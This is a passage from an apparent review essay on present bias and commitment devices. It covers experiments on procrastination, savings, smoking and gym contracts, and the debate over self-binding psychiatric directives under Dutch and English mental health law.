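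Sial and colleagues found that gym members who overestimated their past attendance more also overestimated their future attendance more, and were willing to pay less for an incentive to go. They also expected to come closer to their attendance goals. Sial and colleagues estimated that these members were more naive about their present bias than the others, but no more present-biased. These are correlations, so it is also possible that optimistic people fill gaps in their memory with visits they intended to make.

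### Wrong about oneself or wrong about the week

Someone who plans to work on Monday evening and puts it off may have underestimated her present bias, how busy Monday would be, or both. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020) tried to separate these explanations by reminding students of their past choices.

In each of two weeks, 209 undergraduates divided ten short computer tasks between Monday and Wednesday evening. They chose a split on Monday morning and again on Monday evening, just before starting, and a draw decided which choice counted. They could also say how many extra tasks they would do to make the morning choice more likely to count. At the start of the second week, half of the students read a neutral summary of whether they had moved tasks the previous Monday and how far they had missed their planned bedtimes.

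In the present-bias model, a naive student who learns about her bias will want more commitment but put off just as much, because the work still feels as unpleasant when she has to choose. A student who learns that her Mondays are busier than she thought will plan more realistically and so put off less. Breig and colleagues found both effects. Among students who received no reminder, each additional task put off in the first week was associated with about a third of a task more put off in the second. Among reminded students, this link disappeared. Reminded students who had put off more tasks also became willing to do more extra work in exchange for commitment. Of the students who had moved tasks, the researchers classified 25 per cent as present-biased, 39 per cent as wrong about their time, 21 per cent as both and the rest as neither.

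Those percentages rest on roughly thirty students, because only about 15 per cent put work off in the first week, another 15 per cent brought it forward, and the classification covers only the reminded half. The reasoning also assumes that knowing about one's bias cannot change what one does at the moment of choice. In Ainslie's theory, and in Bénabou and Tirole's, it can, because a student who remembers last Monday may treat this Monday as a test. Some of the students classified as wrong about their time may therefore have been exercising willpower. However, the reminded students who had procrastinated also seem to have planned less work for Monday in the first place, as people would if they had realised how busy they were, though that estimate is imprecise.

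The errors extend beyond copying and clicking. Students went to bed an average of 38 minutes later than planned. Breig and colleagues did not pay students for accurate bedtime predictions, because paying might have led them to go to bed on time. Reminded students became 13 percentage points less likely to go to bed later than they had predicted.

### Changes of plan that are not mistakes

A person can also change her plan because she has learned something. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show how hard this is to rule out. They use an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which about half of the participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week ahead. When the snacks arrived and participants could change their minds, only about 20 per cent chose the healthy one.

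Strack and Taubinsky show that people with no present bias could produce these figures. In their example, a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit on four days out of five. On the fifth she feels gorged and prefers the healthy one by 5 units. If she doesn't know which kind of day it will be, her best choice is to order the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose 38 per cent of people don't know and the rest do. Then about half order the healthy snack in advance, but only 20 per cent want it on the day. Everyone who switches goes from healthy to unhealthy, yet nobody has made a mistake, and a device that held them to their orders would only do harm.

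Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is general. For choices along a single scale, such as how to divide work between two days, changes of mind rule out consistent preferences only if people always reverse their ranking of some pair of options. They know of no experiment that found this. They consider someone who plans to do half a job on the first day but on average does 45 per cent. Depending on what she learns in between and how fast the work becomes tiring, her β could be anything from 0.15 to 8.17.

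Researchers can address this problem by measuring how strongly people prefer one option to the other. Suppose someone ordering a week ahead would give up $1 of later income to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack four times out of five and $5 for the healthy one the fifth time. The healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to her on average. That is less than the $1 she would have given up a week ahead, and new information alone cannot explain the difference. This method works if later money is worth the same to her whether she is hungry or full. In experiments by Augenblick and Rabin and by Fedyk, people choose how much to work at several wages. These experiments meet the same condition well enough that Strack and Taubinsky find the resulting estimates plausible.

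However, prices do not distinguish present bias from optimism. Strack and Taubinsky count a person as consistent only if she judges the odds correctly, so someone who always expects a quieter week than she gets also fails their test. If people judge the odds correctly, new information should make them work more than they predicted about as often as less. A persistent shortfall therefore points to present bias or optimism, and Fedyk's participants, who were too optimistic about how much free time they would have, may well have had both.

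New information also limits how well self-knowledge could help people predict their choices. Strack and Taubinsky cite an experiment in which people chose food in advance and again later, on two occasions. The correlation between how far people switched to unhealthier food on one occasion and on the other was only 0.2 to 0.33, so one switch explains 4 to 11 per cent of the variation in the other. Part of the rest may be measurement error, but even a person who knew her β exactly would often be wrong about her next choice.

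On this evidence, people predict roughly how much they will do, and many know which way they will drift from their plans. They usually underestimate how far they will drift, especially when they predict more than a day or two ahead. These predictions are often accurate enough for someone who plans to remove an option, but not for someone who has to set a fine, because the errors in the table are larger than the one that made the fine of 0.3 fail in the earlier example.

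## Who accepts binding contracts, and do they work?

Overestimating one's ability to stick to a plan does little harm until one stakes something on it. Economists have studied what happens then by offering people commitment contracts, which remove options or impose a penalty and offer no financial gain. Signing one therefore seems to prove that the signer expects to lapse without it.

Many people accept binding contracts. Mariana Carrera and her colleagues, whose gym study *Who Chooses Commitment?* was cited earlier, collected acceptance rates from 33 experiments. On average, 37 per cent of people accepted contracts with a penalty and 45 per cent accepted contracts that removed an option. Acceptance of penalty contracts averaged 22 per cent when people risked their own money and 47 per cent when the experimenters supplied it. Even 22 per cent is puzzlingly high, because Laibson's calculations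 imply that hardly anyone should want a device that costs something.

### Locked savings and smokers' deposits

In the best-known test of a locked savings account, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank customers in the Philippines an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. According to *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018), 28 per cent opened one, and savings rose by 81 per cent on average. But customers did not have to keep adding money, and half of those who opened an account never made another deposit. Only 6 of the 62 who had chosen a sum reached it within a year.

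A locked account also appeals to people without self-control problems, because it keeps money away from a spouse or from relatives who might ask for a loan. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, therefore tested a contract aimed at a single temptation, smoking. Marketers for a Philippine bank approached smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account with a minimum deposit of 50 pesos, about a dollar. For most of them, the offer included weekly visits from a collector to pick up further deposits. After six months, account holders took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back without interest, and the bank gave everyone else's deposits to charity.

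Only 83 smokers signed the contract, or 11 per cent of those offered it. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and two thirds of them failed the test. A year after the offer, the bank tested everyone it could find, at short notice and with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which 9 to 15 per cent passed, depending on how one counts the people the bank could not test.

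Signed contracts can hardly explain all of the difference between the smokers who were offered one and the control group. In the largest of the three rounds, 11.5 per cent of smokers with the offer passed the test, against 8.5 per cent of the control group, counting everyone without a result as a smoker. Only 49 of the 515 smokers with the offer signed, and about nine of those passed. Even if none of the nine would have quit without a contract, they account for less than two of the three percentage points. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer itself may have made quitting seem more possible to people who declined it. Chance could also explain part of the gap, which was only marginally significant in that round. Two of the three researchers had ties to a company that offers commitment contracts online, including Karlan, who was its president.

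Before they heard about the contract, 74 per cent of the smokers who later signed said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who declined. Signers were also more likely to say that they avoided places that made them want to smoke (66 against 51 per cent), though this difference was no longer significant once Giné and colleagues controlled for other characteristics. The signers seem to have been wary of cigarettes but confident that they would quit, and most of them were overconfident.

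### Penalties that savers chose themselves

John tested what happens when people set their own penalty. She surveyed 913 people in low-income areas of Mindanao, where Giné and colleagues had also worked. Each person drew up a savings plan for a coming expense, such as school fees, and received an ordinary bank account. A randomly chosen half could then turn the plan into a contract, with fixed deposits every week or two and a penalty for stopping, which the bank would give to charity. A quarter could instead open a locked account like the one Ashraf and her colleagues designed.

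Twenty-seven per cent of people offered the instalment contract accepted it, and 42 per cent of those offered the locked account did. By the dates in people's plans, about four months later on average, offering instalments had raised bank savings by 429 pesos, or roughly three days' wages, and offering the locked account had raised them by 148 pesos. John's estimates include people who turned the offer down, so the effect on those who kept up their instalments must have been much larger.

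But 55 per cent of the people who signed the instalment contract defaulted and paid the penalty they had chosen, between 150 and 300 pesos, or about a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters stopped after the opening deposit, and most other clients finished the plan. John infers from this pattern that bad luck was not the main cause, because illness or lost work would have interrupted savers at every stage. She thinks many penalties were too small to outweigh the temptation to skip a deposit, as the fine of 0.3 is in the running example.

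Marketers may have talked people into signing at their doorsteps, but John's measure of awareness suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The measure combined signs of inconsistency in people's choices with their reports of how strongly temptation affected them. Among people with the same degree of inconsistency, the more aware signed less often, but those of them who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Doorstep persuasion would not explain these differences among signers.

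Failure rates above 50% are common in such trials. In John's literature survey, people who placed commercial bets on losing weight, with an average stake of $143, won only a fifth of the time. Only about a third of the patients in India who paid in advance for blood pressure check-ups attended any. People who fail to meet the terms are not always worse off, since they may have gained from trying. Several of Giné and colleagues' clients said they had cut down on cigarettes without quitting.

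A device without a deposit avoids this kind of loss. The review *Commitment devices* (2010) distinguishes hard commitments from soft ones, whose penalty is mainly psychological. A clinic appointment is a soft commitment, because a patient who misses it lets someone down but forfeits no money. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues treat appointments this way in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2025), and in the title of their 2021 working paper they called appointments "A More Effective Commitment Device for Health Behaviors". One advantage for someone who underestimates her bias is that she does not have to work out in advance how large a penalty she needs.

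### Contracts that people can try repeatedly

A smoker who signs a six-month contract learns whether it suits her only when it ends, but people in two studies in India could choose repeatedly. In one, the economist Frank Schilbach let drinkers choose between a certain payment and one they would receive only if sober. John reports that 49 per cent chose the conditional payment when it was as large as the certain one, and 32 per cent still chose it when doing so cost them money. Those who chose it passed the alcohol test 63 per cent of the time. She counts the commitment device as a success because heavy daytime drinking fell.

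Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, ran a 13-month experiment at an Indian data-entry firm. According to *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL, it covered 102 workers, who usually earned 0.03 rupees for each accurate field. On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. They earned the usual rate if they met it and half that rate if they missed it. Someone who set a target of 5,000 accurate fields and entered 4,900 would therefore earn 73.50 rupees instead of 147, and setting a target could never raise her pay for the same output.

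Workers set a target 36 per cent of the time. Kaur and colleagues estimate that setting one raised output by 6 per cent, the same increase an 18 per cent wage rise would have produced. John singles this study out as one in which people generally kept to their contracts, and notes that the penalty was large and the targets cautious. Because the researchers had fixed the penalty, workers had to judge only how much they could enter in a day, which they had practised for months.

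The experiment also measured present bias through workers' output. The firm paid everyone weekly, on paydays that the researchers assigned at random. Output was 8 per cent higher on paydays than at the start of the pay week, as one would expect if people work harder when the money is close. An exponential discounter would behave like this only if she discounted by 4 per cent a day, which would make money a year away worth less than a millionth of its face value.

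Employers have a reason to supply commitment devices that does not apply to cigarette sellers, for example, because firms lose output when workers put off work they want to do. Kaur and colleagues suggest that fixed hours, production minimums and bonuses for meeting targets may therefore serve workers as commitment devices, although firms also have other reasons to use them. If so, many people bind themselves by taking a job, without having to ask for a commitment contract.

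### Gym members who accepted opposite contracts

Carrera and colleagues looked more closely at what it means when someone signs a binding contract. They recruited 1,248 members of a university-affiliated gym in the American Midwest and recorded their visits for four weeks. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times. They also chose between the certain $80 and $80 only if they came fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. The researchers then randomly selected which choice or incentive would count.

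The table gives the share of members who accepted each contract. The last column gives the researchers' estimate of the average loss that contracts for more visits caused the people who accepted them.

| Threshold over four weeks | Accepted "more visits" | Accepted "fewer visits" | Accepted "fewer" among those who accepted "more" | Average loss from "more visits" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% | $7.91 |
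| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% | $18.69 |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% | $10.51 |

The first column resembles the results of earlier experiments, which researchers would usually have interpreted as evidence of widespread awareness of self-control problems. The third column is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. A person who wants to make herself go at least 12 times has no reason to accept a contract that costs her $80 if she does. Yet people who accepted one contract were more likely than average to accept its opposite. Of those who accepted "fewer" at 12 visits, 67 per cent also accepted "more", compared with 49 per cent of all members.

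The members had not simply misread the questions. Those who expected to visit often thought they were likely to succeed under a "more" contract and unlikely to under a "fewer" one. Only a few failed the attention and comprehension checks, and excluding them lowered acceptance of the "fewer" contracts from 31 to 30 per cent. Nor did most people accept a "fewer" contract because it would not affect them, since members who expected to go well over the limit accepted it nearly as often as the rest.

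The contracts got people to exercise more. In the last round of the experiment, Carrera and colleagues randomly gave some members the 12-visit incentive, whether or not they had wanted it. Those who had wanted it made 3.51 more visits than similar members without an incentive, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 5.7. Those who had turned it down made 4.04 more, so wanting the contract was no sign that it would work better. Of the members who had wanted it, 35 per cent fell short of 12 visits and lost the $80.

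To work out whether people were better off, the researchers used a present-bias model in which a member decides each day whether to go. They estimate that the average member values the later benefit of one visit at $9.66. Her β is 0.55, so on the day she counts that benefit as 0.55 × 9.66 = $5.31 and goes only if the effort feels like less than that. She believes her β is 0.84, so she expects to go whenever the effort feels like less than 0.84 × 9.66 = $8.11. Without any incentive, members also overestimated their attendance, predicting an average of 11.5 visits in four weeks but making 7.2.

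Averaged over everyone who could choose the 12-visit contract, the extra exercise brought $10.88 in benefits and cost $9.68 in effort. That gain of about a dollar is much smaller than the money people forfeited, so those who accepted ended up $18.69 worse off on average. A reward of $1.90 per visit for every member would have produced the same number of extra visits with a larger net benefit. The reward would have spread those visits over all members and all four weeks, whereas people under the contract did much of their extra exercise near the deadline.

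These losses depend on the model and on counting a person's long-run view as her real interest. They also come from one gym and one size of payment. Carrera and colleagues say that other contracts might help people, and that larger stakes might make people choose more carefully. Still, their participants were well educated and good with numbers, so other people probably make the same mistakes.

### Why a signature is weak evidence of self-prediction

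Mistakes alone can lead many people to accept a contract. Carrera and colleagues give the example of an offer that only 5 per cent of people want, where everyone has a one in ten chance of choosing the wrong option. In that case, 4.5 per cent of people accept because they want the contract and 9.5 per cent accept by mistake. The total is 14 per cent, nearly three times the real demand. If mistakes explain much of the demand, the people most prone to them will tend to accept both kinds of contract, as the gym members did.

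Some people also accept because they like to say yes, feel that they should, or assume that a bank or a university would not offer them something useless. Only 17 of the 33 studies that Carrera and colleagues collected mention such explanations. Charging for the contract is one way to test these explanations. In a laboratory experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, 59 per cent of participants accepted a free restriction on their later choices, though the researchers classified only 33 per cent as present-biased. Demand fell substantially when the restriction had even a small price. Schilbach's study is better evidence that people want to bind themselves, since a third of the drinkers in it gave up money to be paid only when sober.

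A person may also sign because she misjudges her future behavior. The researchers gave a random half of the gym members information about their own past visits before they chose. In the later rounds, these members also had to estimate their average attendance from a graph of the past twenty weeks, and they learned that earlier participants had overestimated theirs by about one visit a week. This fuller version lowered the average believed β from 0.86 to 0.78, closer to the true value of about 0.54 in both groups. Acceptance of the contracts for more visits fell by 8 percentage points.

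People who expect to lapse may want help but still decline a contract because its penalty is too small to stop them. In the running example, the person who believes that her β is 0.58 accepts a fine of 0.3 because she thinks it will make her wait. If she learns that her β is 0.55, she sees that she would take the 6 anyway and pay the fine, so she declines, although she would gladly accept a fine of 0.6. Similarly, a gym member who learns how often she stays at home may conclude that she would miss the target of 12 visits even with $80 at stake.

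Carrera and colleagues found signs of awareness in what members would pay for rewards. Offered $1 for each visit, members expected to earn $12.92 from 12.92 visits, but they valued the offer at $18.30 on average. Someone who trusts herself to go as often as she should would not value it at more than she expects to earn. The difference suggests that members valued the encouragement to go as well as the money, though some may also have overvalued the offer out of politeness. The researchers therefore relied mainly on increases in rewards of $1 or more, and still found that members valued each extra visit at about $1.78 beyond the money. The fuller information raised this premium. Better self-prediction thus increased members' demand for help with going to the gym and reduced their demand for a contract that many would have broken.

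### When awareness and binding go together

Other studies find that people who need binding do seek it out. Among Kaur and colleagues' data-entry workers, those whose output rose more than average towards payday were 49 per cent more likely to set a target. They also gained much more from it. The researchers estimate that a target raised their output by 28 per cent, the same increase that an 85 per cent wage rise would produce.

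This pattern developed with experience. In the early weeks many workers tried targets, whether or not they worked less hard when payday was far off. After two months, those with a strong payday effect were 20 percentage points more likely than the others to set a target. The payday effect did not shrink, so they had not become more patient. They seem to have learned which contract suited them by choosing repeatedly, which a gym member who chooses once cannot do. This gives some support to the theory of the sophisticated planner, but it does not show how the workers learned. A worker could notice that she earned more on days with a target, keep setting one, and never forecast how hard she would work without it.

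Workers were no more likely to set a target the evening before than on the morning itself, although present bias should make the restriction more attractive further in advance. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers often waited to see how their commute had gone or whether the network was slow. When there was little such uncertainty, workers did set targets more often the evening before. The researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the data.

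The link between present bias and binding is inconsistent across studies. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that more biased people were more likely to bind themselves, while a field experiment on food choice by Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Sprenger found the opposite. In the Philippine study by Ashraf and her colleagues, women who were impatient about money were more likely to open the locked account, but impatient men were not, nor were women who were impatient about rice or ice cream. The results are inconsistent partly because people can be present-biased without knowing it. In John's trial, bias predicted who would default but did not, on its own, predict who would sign.

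Bernasconi, in *Retirement and commitments with present-biased preferences*, uses a representative German survey to measure people's present bias separately from their awareness of it. He compares each person's ideal weight, the weight they predicted and the weight they later had. He classifies someone as naive if she predicted that she would reach her ideal weight but missed it, and as fully sophisticated if she foresaw the whole shortfall. He then looks at whether these people hold illiquid assets, which they cannot readily turn into cash. In his model, such assets stop a sophisticated worker from spending her savings too early. They also give her a reason to keep working when she would otherwise be tempted to retire, because she cannot live on them yet.

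Fully sophisticated people were 13 percentage points more likely to hold illiquid assets than either naive or time-consistent people, an increase of about 60 per cent. They also retired 1.9 years later than naive people, who retired 1.6 years earlier than time-consistent people. This is the clearest sign in these studies that people who foresee their lapses bind themselves and benefit, but Bernasconi describes it as a correlation. People who predict their weight accurately may be better at planning in general, and they may hold illiquid assets for reasons unrelated to self-control.

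People who foresaw only part of their bias behaved like people who foresaw none of it. Bernasconi's explanation is that they saw too little benefit in binding themselves to do it. In John's account, by contrast, people with partial foresight are the most likely to sign a weak contract and then default. The difference may be that Bernasconi's savers had to arrange their own illiquid assets, while a marketer brought John's contract to people's homes. People who are partly aware of their bias may not look for a commitment device, but may still accept one that is too weak when somebody offers it.

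## Should a Ulysses contract be enforced against the later self?

A smoker who has signed a commitment contract can still smoke if she accepts the loss of her deposit. In a Ulysses contract, she would tell other people in advance to override her, as Odysseus told his crew. Psychiatrists and lawyers have taken this idea furthest in the self-binding directive. It is meant for people whose severe illness comes in episodes, such as those with bipolar disorder, which causes periods of depression and of mania (abnormally high mood and energy). During a severe episode they often lose the ability to make decisions about treatment, and they regain it as they recover. A patient writes the directive while she is well, instructing clinicians to admit or treat her when specified signs appear, even if she then refuses.

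The usual purpose of a Ulysses contract is to allow earlier treatment. Clinicians can generally treat people against their will only when there is a serious risk of harm, a threshold some patients reach too late or never quite reach. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham et al., 2023) quotes a patient who said nobody could have admitted them under the ordinary rule because "I just don't reach that level".

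### One directive, step by step

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, and new rules took effect on 1 January 2020 as part of its act on compulsory mental health care. Van Melle and her colleagues interviewed 21 people there: seven patients with a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. A psychologist described one patient's directive. If the patient develops manic symptoms, or reduces or stops her medication, clinicians are to admit her immediately and start compulsory treatment with a drug she has named.

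The rules for writing such a document appear in Internetconsultatie.nl's *Geconsolideerde tekst wetsvoorstel*, a consultation text that merges the act as it stood in April 2023 with proposed amendments. The patient must be at least 16, and she writes the directive together with the clinician responsible for her care. An independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that she can reasonably judge her own interests in the matter, which is the Dutch test of decision-making capacity. The directive has to contain:

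- the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm;
- the kinds of care she accepts and how long they may last;
- the circumstances in which compulsory care ends;
- the period for which the directive is valid;
- the relatives or friends whom clinicians should contact.

She signs it with her clinician and the medical director, who sends copies to the care provider and the public prosecutor, among others.

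When the signs appear, her clinicians still need a court's permission. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, a judge who authorises compulsory care must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that the disorder creates a risk of harm to her or to others, that the proposed care is proportionate and likely to work, and that there is no voluntary alternative. Some of the people van Melle and her colleagues interviewed expected a directive to allow treatment before the usual threshold of serious harm. Under the proposed amendments, the circumstances named in the directive would have to arise and the ordinary criteria would still have to be met. But under the act, a considerable risk of serious financial damage or neglect counts as serious harm, so a judge need not wait until somebody is in physical danger.

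A comparison of three European countries, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that authorisation can take more than four weeks, while a patient can deteriorate within days. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but the authorisation did not arrive within the expected three days. Under the proposed amendments, clinicians could begin temporary compulsory care as soon as the prosecutor had applied to the judge. Van Melle and her colleagues favour a decision within 24 hours, after the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts jointly request it and the judge hears the patient.

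The patient can change or revoke the directive, but revoking it requires the same steps as writing it. Someone in a manic episode can't cancel it by tearing it up, because she would need a new certificate of capacity. Read literally, the rule means that even a patient who is well needs her clinician and the medical director to sign before she can withdraw, which is why the expiry date matters. The act also gives refusals some protection. Clinicians must respect a patient's wishes about compulsory care unless she cannot judge her interests and her wish goes against them, her life is in acute danger, or there is a considerable risk of serious harm to others.

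Van Melle and her colleagues describe completion rates for directives under the Dutch law as very low, and they struggled to find patients who had one. Some professionals had not heard of directives, and since the court might take a month, a psychiatrist could reasonably ask whether the work was worth it. Directives can also fail through poor communication. One patient had used hers to request medication as soon as she was admitted, but the outpatient team told the ward about it only a week later.

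### Advance choice documents in England and Wales

Parliament has chosen something weaker for England and Wales. The Mental Health Act 2025 received royal assent on 18 December 2025, after a process that began with an independent review the government set up in 2017 (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). Section 44 introduces the advance choice document, a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about admission, detention or treatment for a mental disorder. The person must have capacity when writing it, and it covers only matters on which they later lack capacity.

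Health authorities will have to make information about these documents available and help the patients they consider suitable to write one, including by offering a conversation with someone qualified. When planning this, they must consider the particular benefits of writing one within 12 months of leaving hospital. Clinicians will have to "have regard" to the document. NHS Providers, the association of health service trusts, takes this to mean that clinicians must give a reason if they don't follow it.

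A patient could use such a document to write "admit me even if I refuse". Clinicians would have to consider her request, but section 44 gives them no new power to carry it out, so they would still have to meet the ordinary conditions for detaining her. The document is therefore a Ulysses contract only in a weak sense. *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025* lists the first parts of the act to come into force, in December 2025 and February 2026, and section 44 is not among them. Camden Council's *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025* tells practitioners to expect no substantial changes before 2027 and to work under the 1983 act until then.

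### What patients think

The largest study of patients' opinions comes from Britain, which has no directive of the Dutch kind. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. It asked whether a "self-binding statement", in which a person asks others to respect her care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode, was a good idea. Of 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77 per cent) said definitely or probably yes, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent said no. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the reasons given by 565 of these respondents, 82 per cent of whom were in favour. The table shows how often supporters and opponents gave the main reasons.

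| Reason | In favour (463 people) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My thinking is distorted when I am unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking can be valid when I am unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Overriding people is disrespectful or violates their rights | under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Practical worries about writing or applying a directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Supporters mostly argued from their own past episodes. Many described a distinct shift into a state in which they could not make good decisions, and only eight mentioned suicide prevention as a benefit. One supporter, who already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Experience of compulsion did not put people off either, as 36 per cent of supporters had been detained in hospital against their will at some time, compared with 25 per cent of opponents.

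These figures probably overstate support among patients in general. Fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list, including carers, completed a questionnaire, and those interested in planning ahead were more likely to do so. The researchers began the question by telling people that some consider such a statement a good idea. They chose this wording to stimulate critical thinking, but it may also have encouraged agreement. The question didn't mention force. Gergel and her colleagues excluded 56 written answers, mainly because it was unclear whether the respondents had understood the idea.

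People who have lived with an enforceable directive can judge it better than people who have to imagine one, but there are few of them. The seven Dutch patients had all chosen to write one, and three of them worked in mental health care as peer experts, so van Melle and colleagues warn that their approval may not be typical. They complained mostly about practical problems, such as clinicians failing to follow directives or patients asking for things that no hospital could provide. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier interviews in Germany with patients, relatives and professionals, who had to imagine how an enforceable directive would work. They also raised a more basic worry, that others might influence a patient while she writes her directive.

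Several Dutch interviewees thought directives shortened or prevented compulsory care. The psychologist said that delaying medication could double the length of one patient's stay. The policy expert said that just having a directive reassured some patients enough that they continued treatment voluntarily. None of these studies compared the later health of patients with and without a directive, so the claim that directives reduce harm rests on testimony like this.

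### Which decision should count?

The argument for enforcement has two parts. First, when a patient writes her directive, she can understand and weigh the decision, and an independent doctor has checked this. Unlike a first-time patient, she also knows how her episodes go and what she thought of her refusals afterwards. Second, if she has lost the ability to weigh the decision when she refuses treatment, her refusal doesn't express her judgement, and the closest thing to her judgement is the directive.

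This argument does not extend to ordinary lapses. In the running example, the person who takes the 6 units understands both options and could explain her choice. She may have good reason to pay a fine or lock something away, but a friend who held her down could not claim that she was unable to decide. The loss of capacity justifies force in the psychiatric case. A change of preference, even a predictable one that she regrets, is not enough.

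Some writers would drop the condition that the patient must have lost capacity. Gergel and her colleagues describe one proposal to enforce directives whether or not the patient still has capacity, and others that would use risk or the patient's long-term values as the test instead. These proposals address a real difficulty, because a directive is most useful early in an episode, when the patient may still have some capacity. But most survey respondents seem to have assumed that a directive would apply only once their thinking was impaired, so their support is not evidence for enforcing one against someone who can still decide.

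Opponents of directives reply that a refusal is a decision even when it comes from someone who is ill. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one survey respondent wrote, with the right to make bad decisions. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities similarly holds that denying people legal authority over their lives because of impaired decision-making is discrimination, and it has called for an end to involuntary treatment. Yet it also supports everyone's right to plan in advance. These positions conflict when someone has asked for her later refusal to be overridden. Gergel and colleagues argue that a directive is itself an exercise of legal authority. A majority in the survey can't settle this, but people who reject directives don't have to write them, so the hard case is the person who wanted one and now objects.

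A patient's later objection may also be a change of mind that has nothing to do with illness. One respondent pointed out that people change their views without updating their documents. Another valued mania as a time of being happy and productive, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway. One of the Dutch patients had written that a bit of excitement was still acceptable, then found it hard to say where excitement ended and hypomania, a milder form of mania, began.

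An early trigger makes needless admissions more likely. Suppose a compulsory admission lowers the patient's well-being by 6 units and an untreated episode would lower it by 10 a little later. Admitting her at a given sign is worthwhile only if an episode would otherwise follow that sign more than 60 per cent of the time. Stopping her medication may well meet that threshold if she has relapsed each time she did so before, but cheerfulness alone probably doesn't. Waiting for a clearer sign reduces needless admissions, but the episode may then develop faster than the court can act.

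Pressure from other people is harder to detect than incapacity. One respondent rejected directives because of a "very controlling" family. A Dutch psychologist described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one, and thought that the partner and the professionals should each check the other's influence on the directive. The Dutch certificate addresses only part of this problem, because a person can have full capacity and still sign to please a spouse or stay on good terms with a clinic.

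### Schelling on the law and the vow

Schelling asked in his 1982 lecture why the law gives people so little help in binding themselves. Freedom includes the freedom to restrict oneself, since a person whose promises are enforceable can get others to rely on her. Paradoxically, he thought, the law enforces only promises made to somebody else. "One may not contract with himself," he wrote, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, and in a vow they are the same person. In America, a man who enters a residential weight-loss clinic can agree to pay only if it keeps him there, but the clinic can't legally hold him once he asks to leave. He can bind himself by enlisting in the army, because the army has its own interest in keeping him.

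Schelling imagined a law that would let a person sign a contract from which he could not release the other party. Under such a contract, a clinic could keep him in a cell until he had gone thirty days without smoking. If he screamed to get out, an inspector would check why. If he was screaming only about cigarettes, the inspector would certify that the clinic was enforcing the contract, and nobody would need to respond to the screams any further.

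He then listed what could go wrong. The wrong self might sign first, so that Mr Hyde would legally oblige Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. Someone who had sworn off tobacco might learn that he was dying and might as well smoke. He gave most weight to the objection that people could be made to volunteer. He mentioned a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to sterilisation. Once vows are enforceable, employers, parole boards and spouses can demand them.

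Schelling thought psychiatric commitment contracts were in some ways the clearest instance of his subject, but also an extreme one because they involve locking somebody up. He recommended cautious experiments with safeguards, and thought it might take generations to reach a reasonable legal philosophy. The Dutch act is roughly this kind of experiment. The capacity certificate makes it less likely that the wrong self signs first, the expiry date and revocation procedure allow for a change of mind, and a judge has the role of Schelling's inspector. The act offers less protection against pressure to sign.

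His lecture also raises a doubt about the capacity argument. It opens with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them to stop. Hardly anyone thinks they should have stopped, yet Ahab understood exactly what was at stake until the iron touched him. If only a loss of capacity can justify overriding a refusal, the sailors were wrong to hold him down.

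Schelling at first assumed that Ahab's later gratitude would settle the matter, but he changed his mind. If Ahab's other leg became infected and he learned that he must go through the same again, he might withdraw his thanks for fear that the sailors would take them as permission. Gergel and her colleagues cite studies in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment justified. Schelling's point is a reason for caution about such findings, because these patients gave their approval when they no longer had to undergo the treatment. But someone who writes a directive is in a stronger position than Ahab, because she is asking for compulsory treatment in the future and may already have been through it.

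He suspected that looking for the authentic self was a mistake. A patient who pleads to die at night and is glad to be alive at midday may be sincere both times, and a bystander then has to choose fairly between two people's needs. Many survey respondents disagreed, at least about themselves, and described their ill self as someone else. A judge applying a legal test of capacity doesn't need to settle this disagreement or have a theory of the self, because the test is only whether the person can understand and weigh this decision now.

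### Memory and other people's testimony

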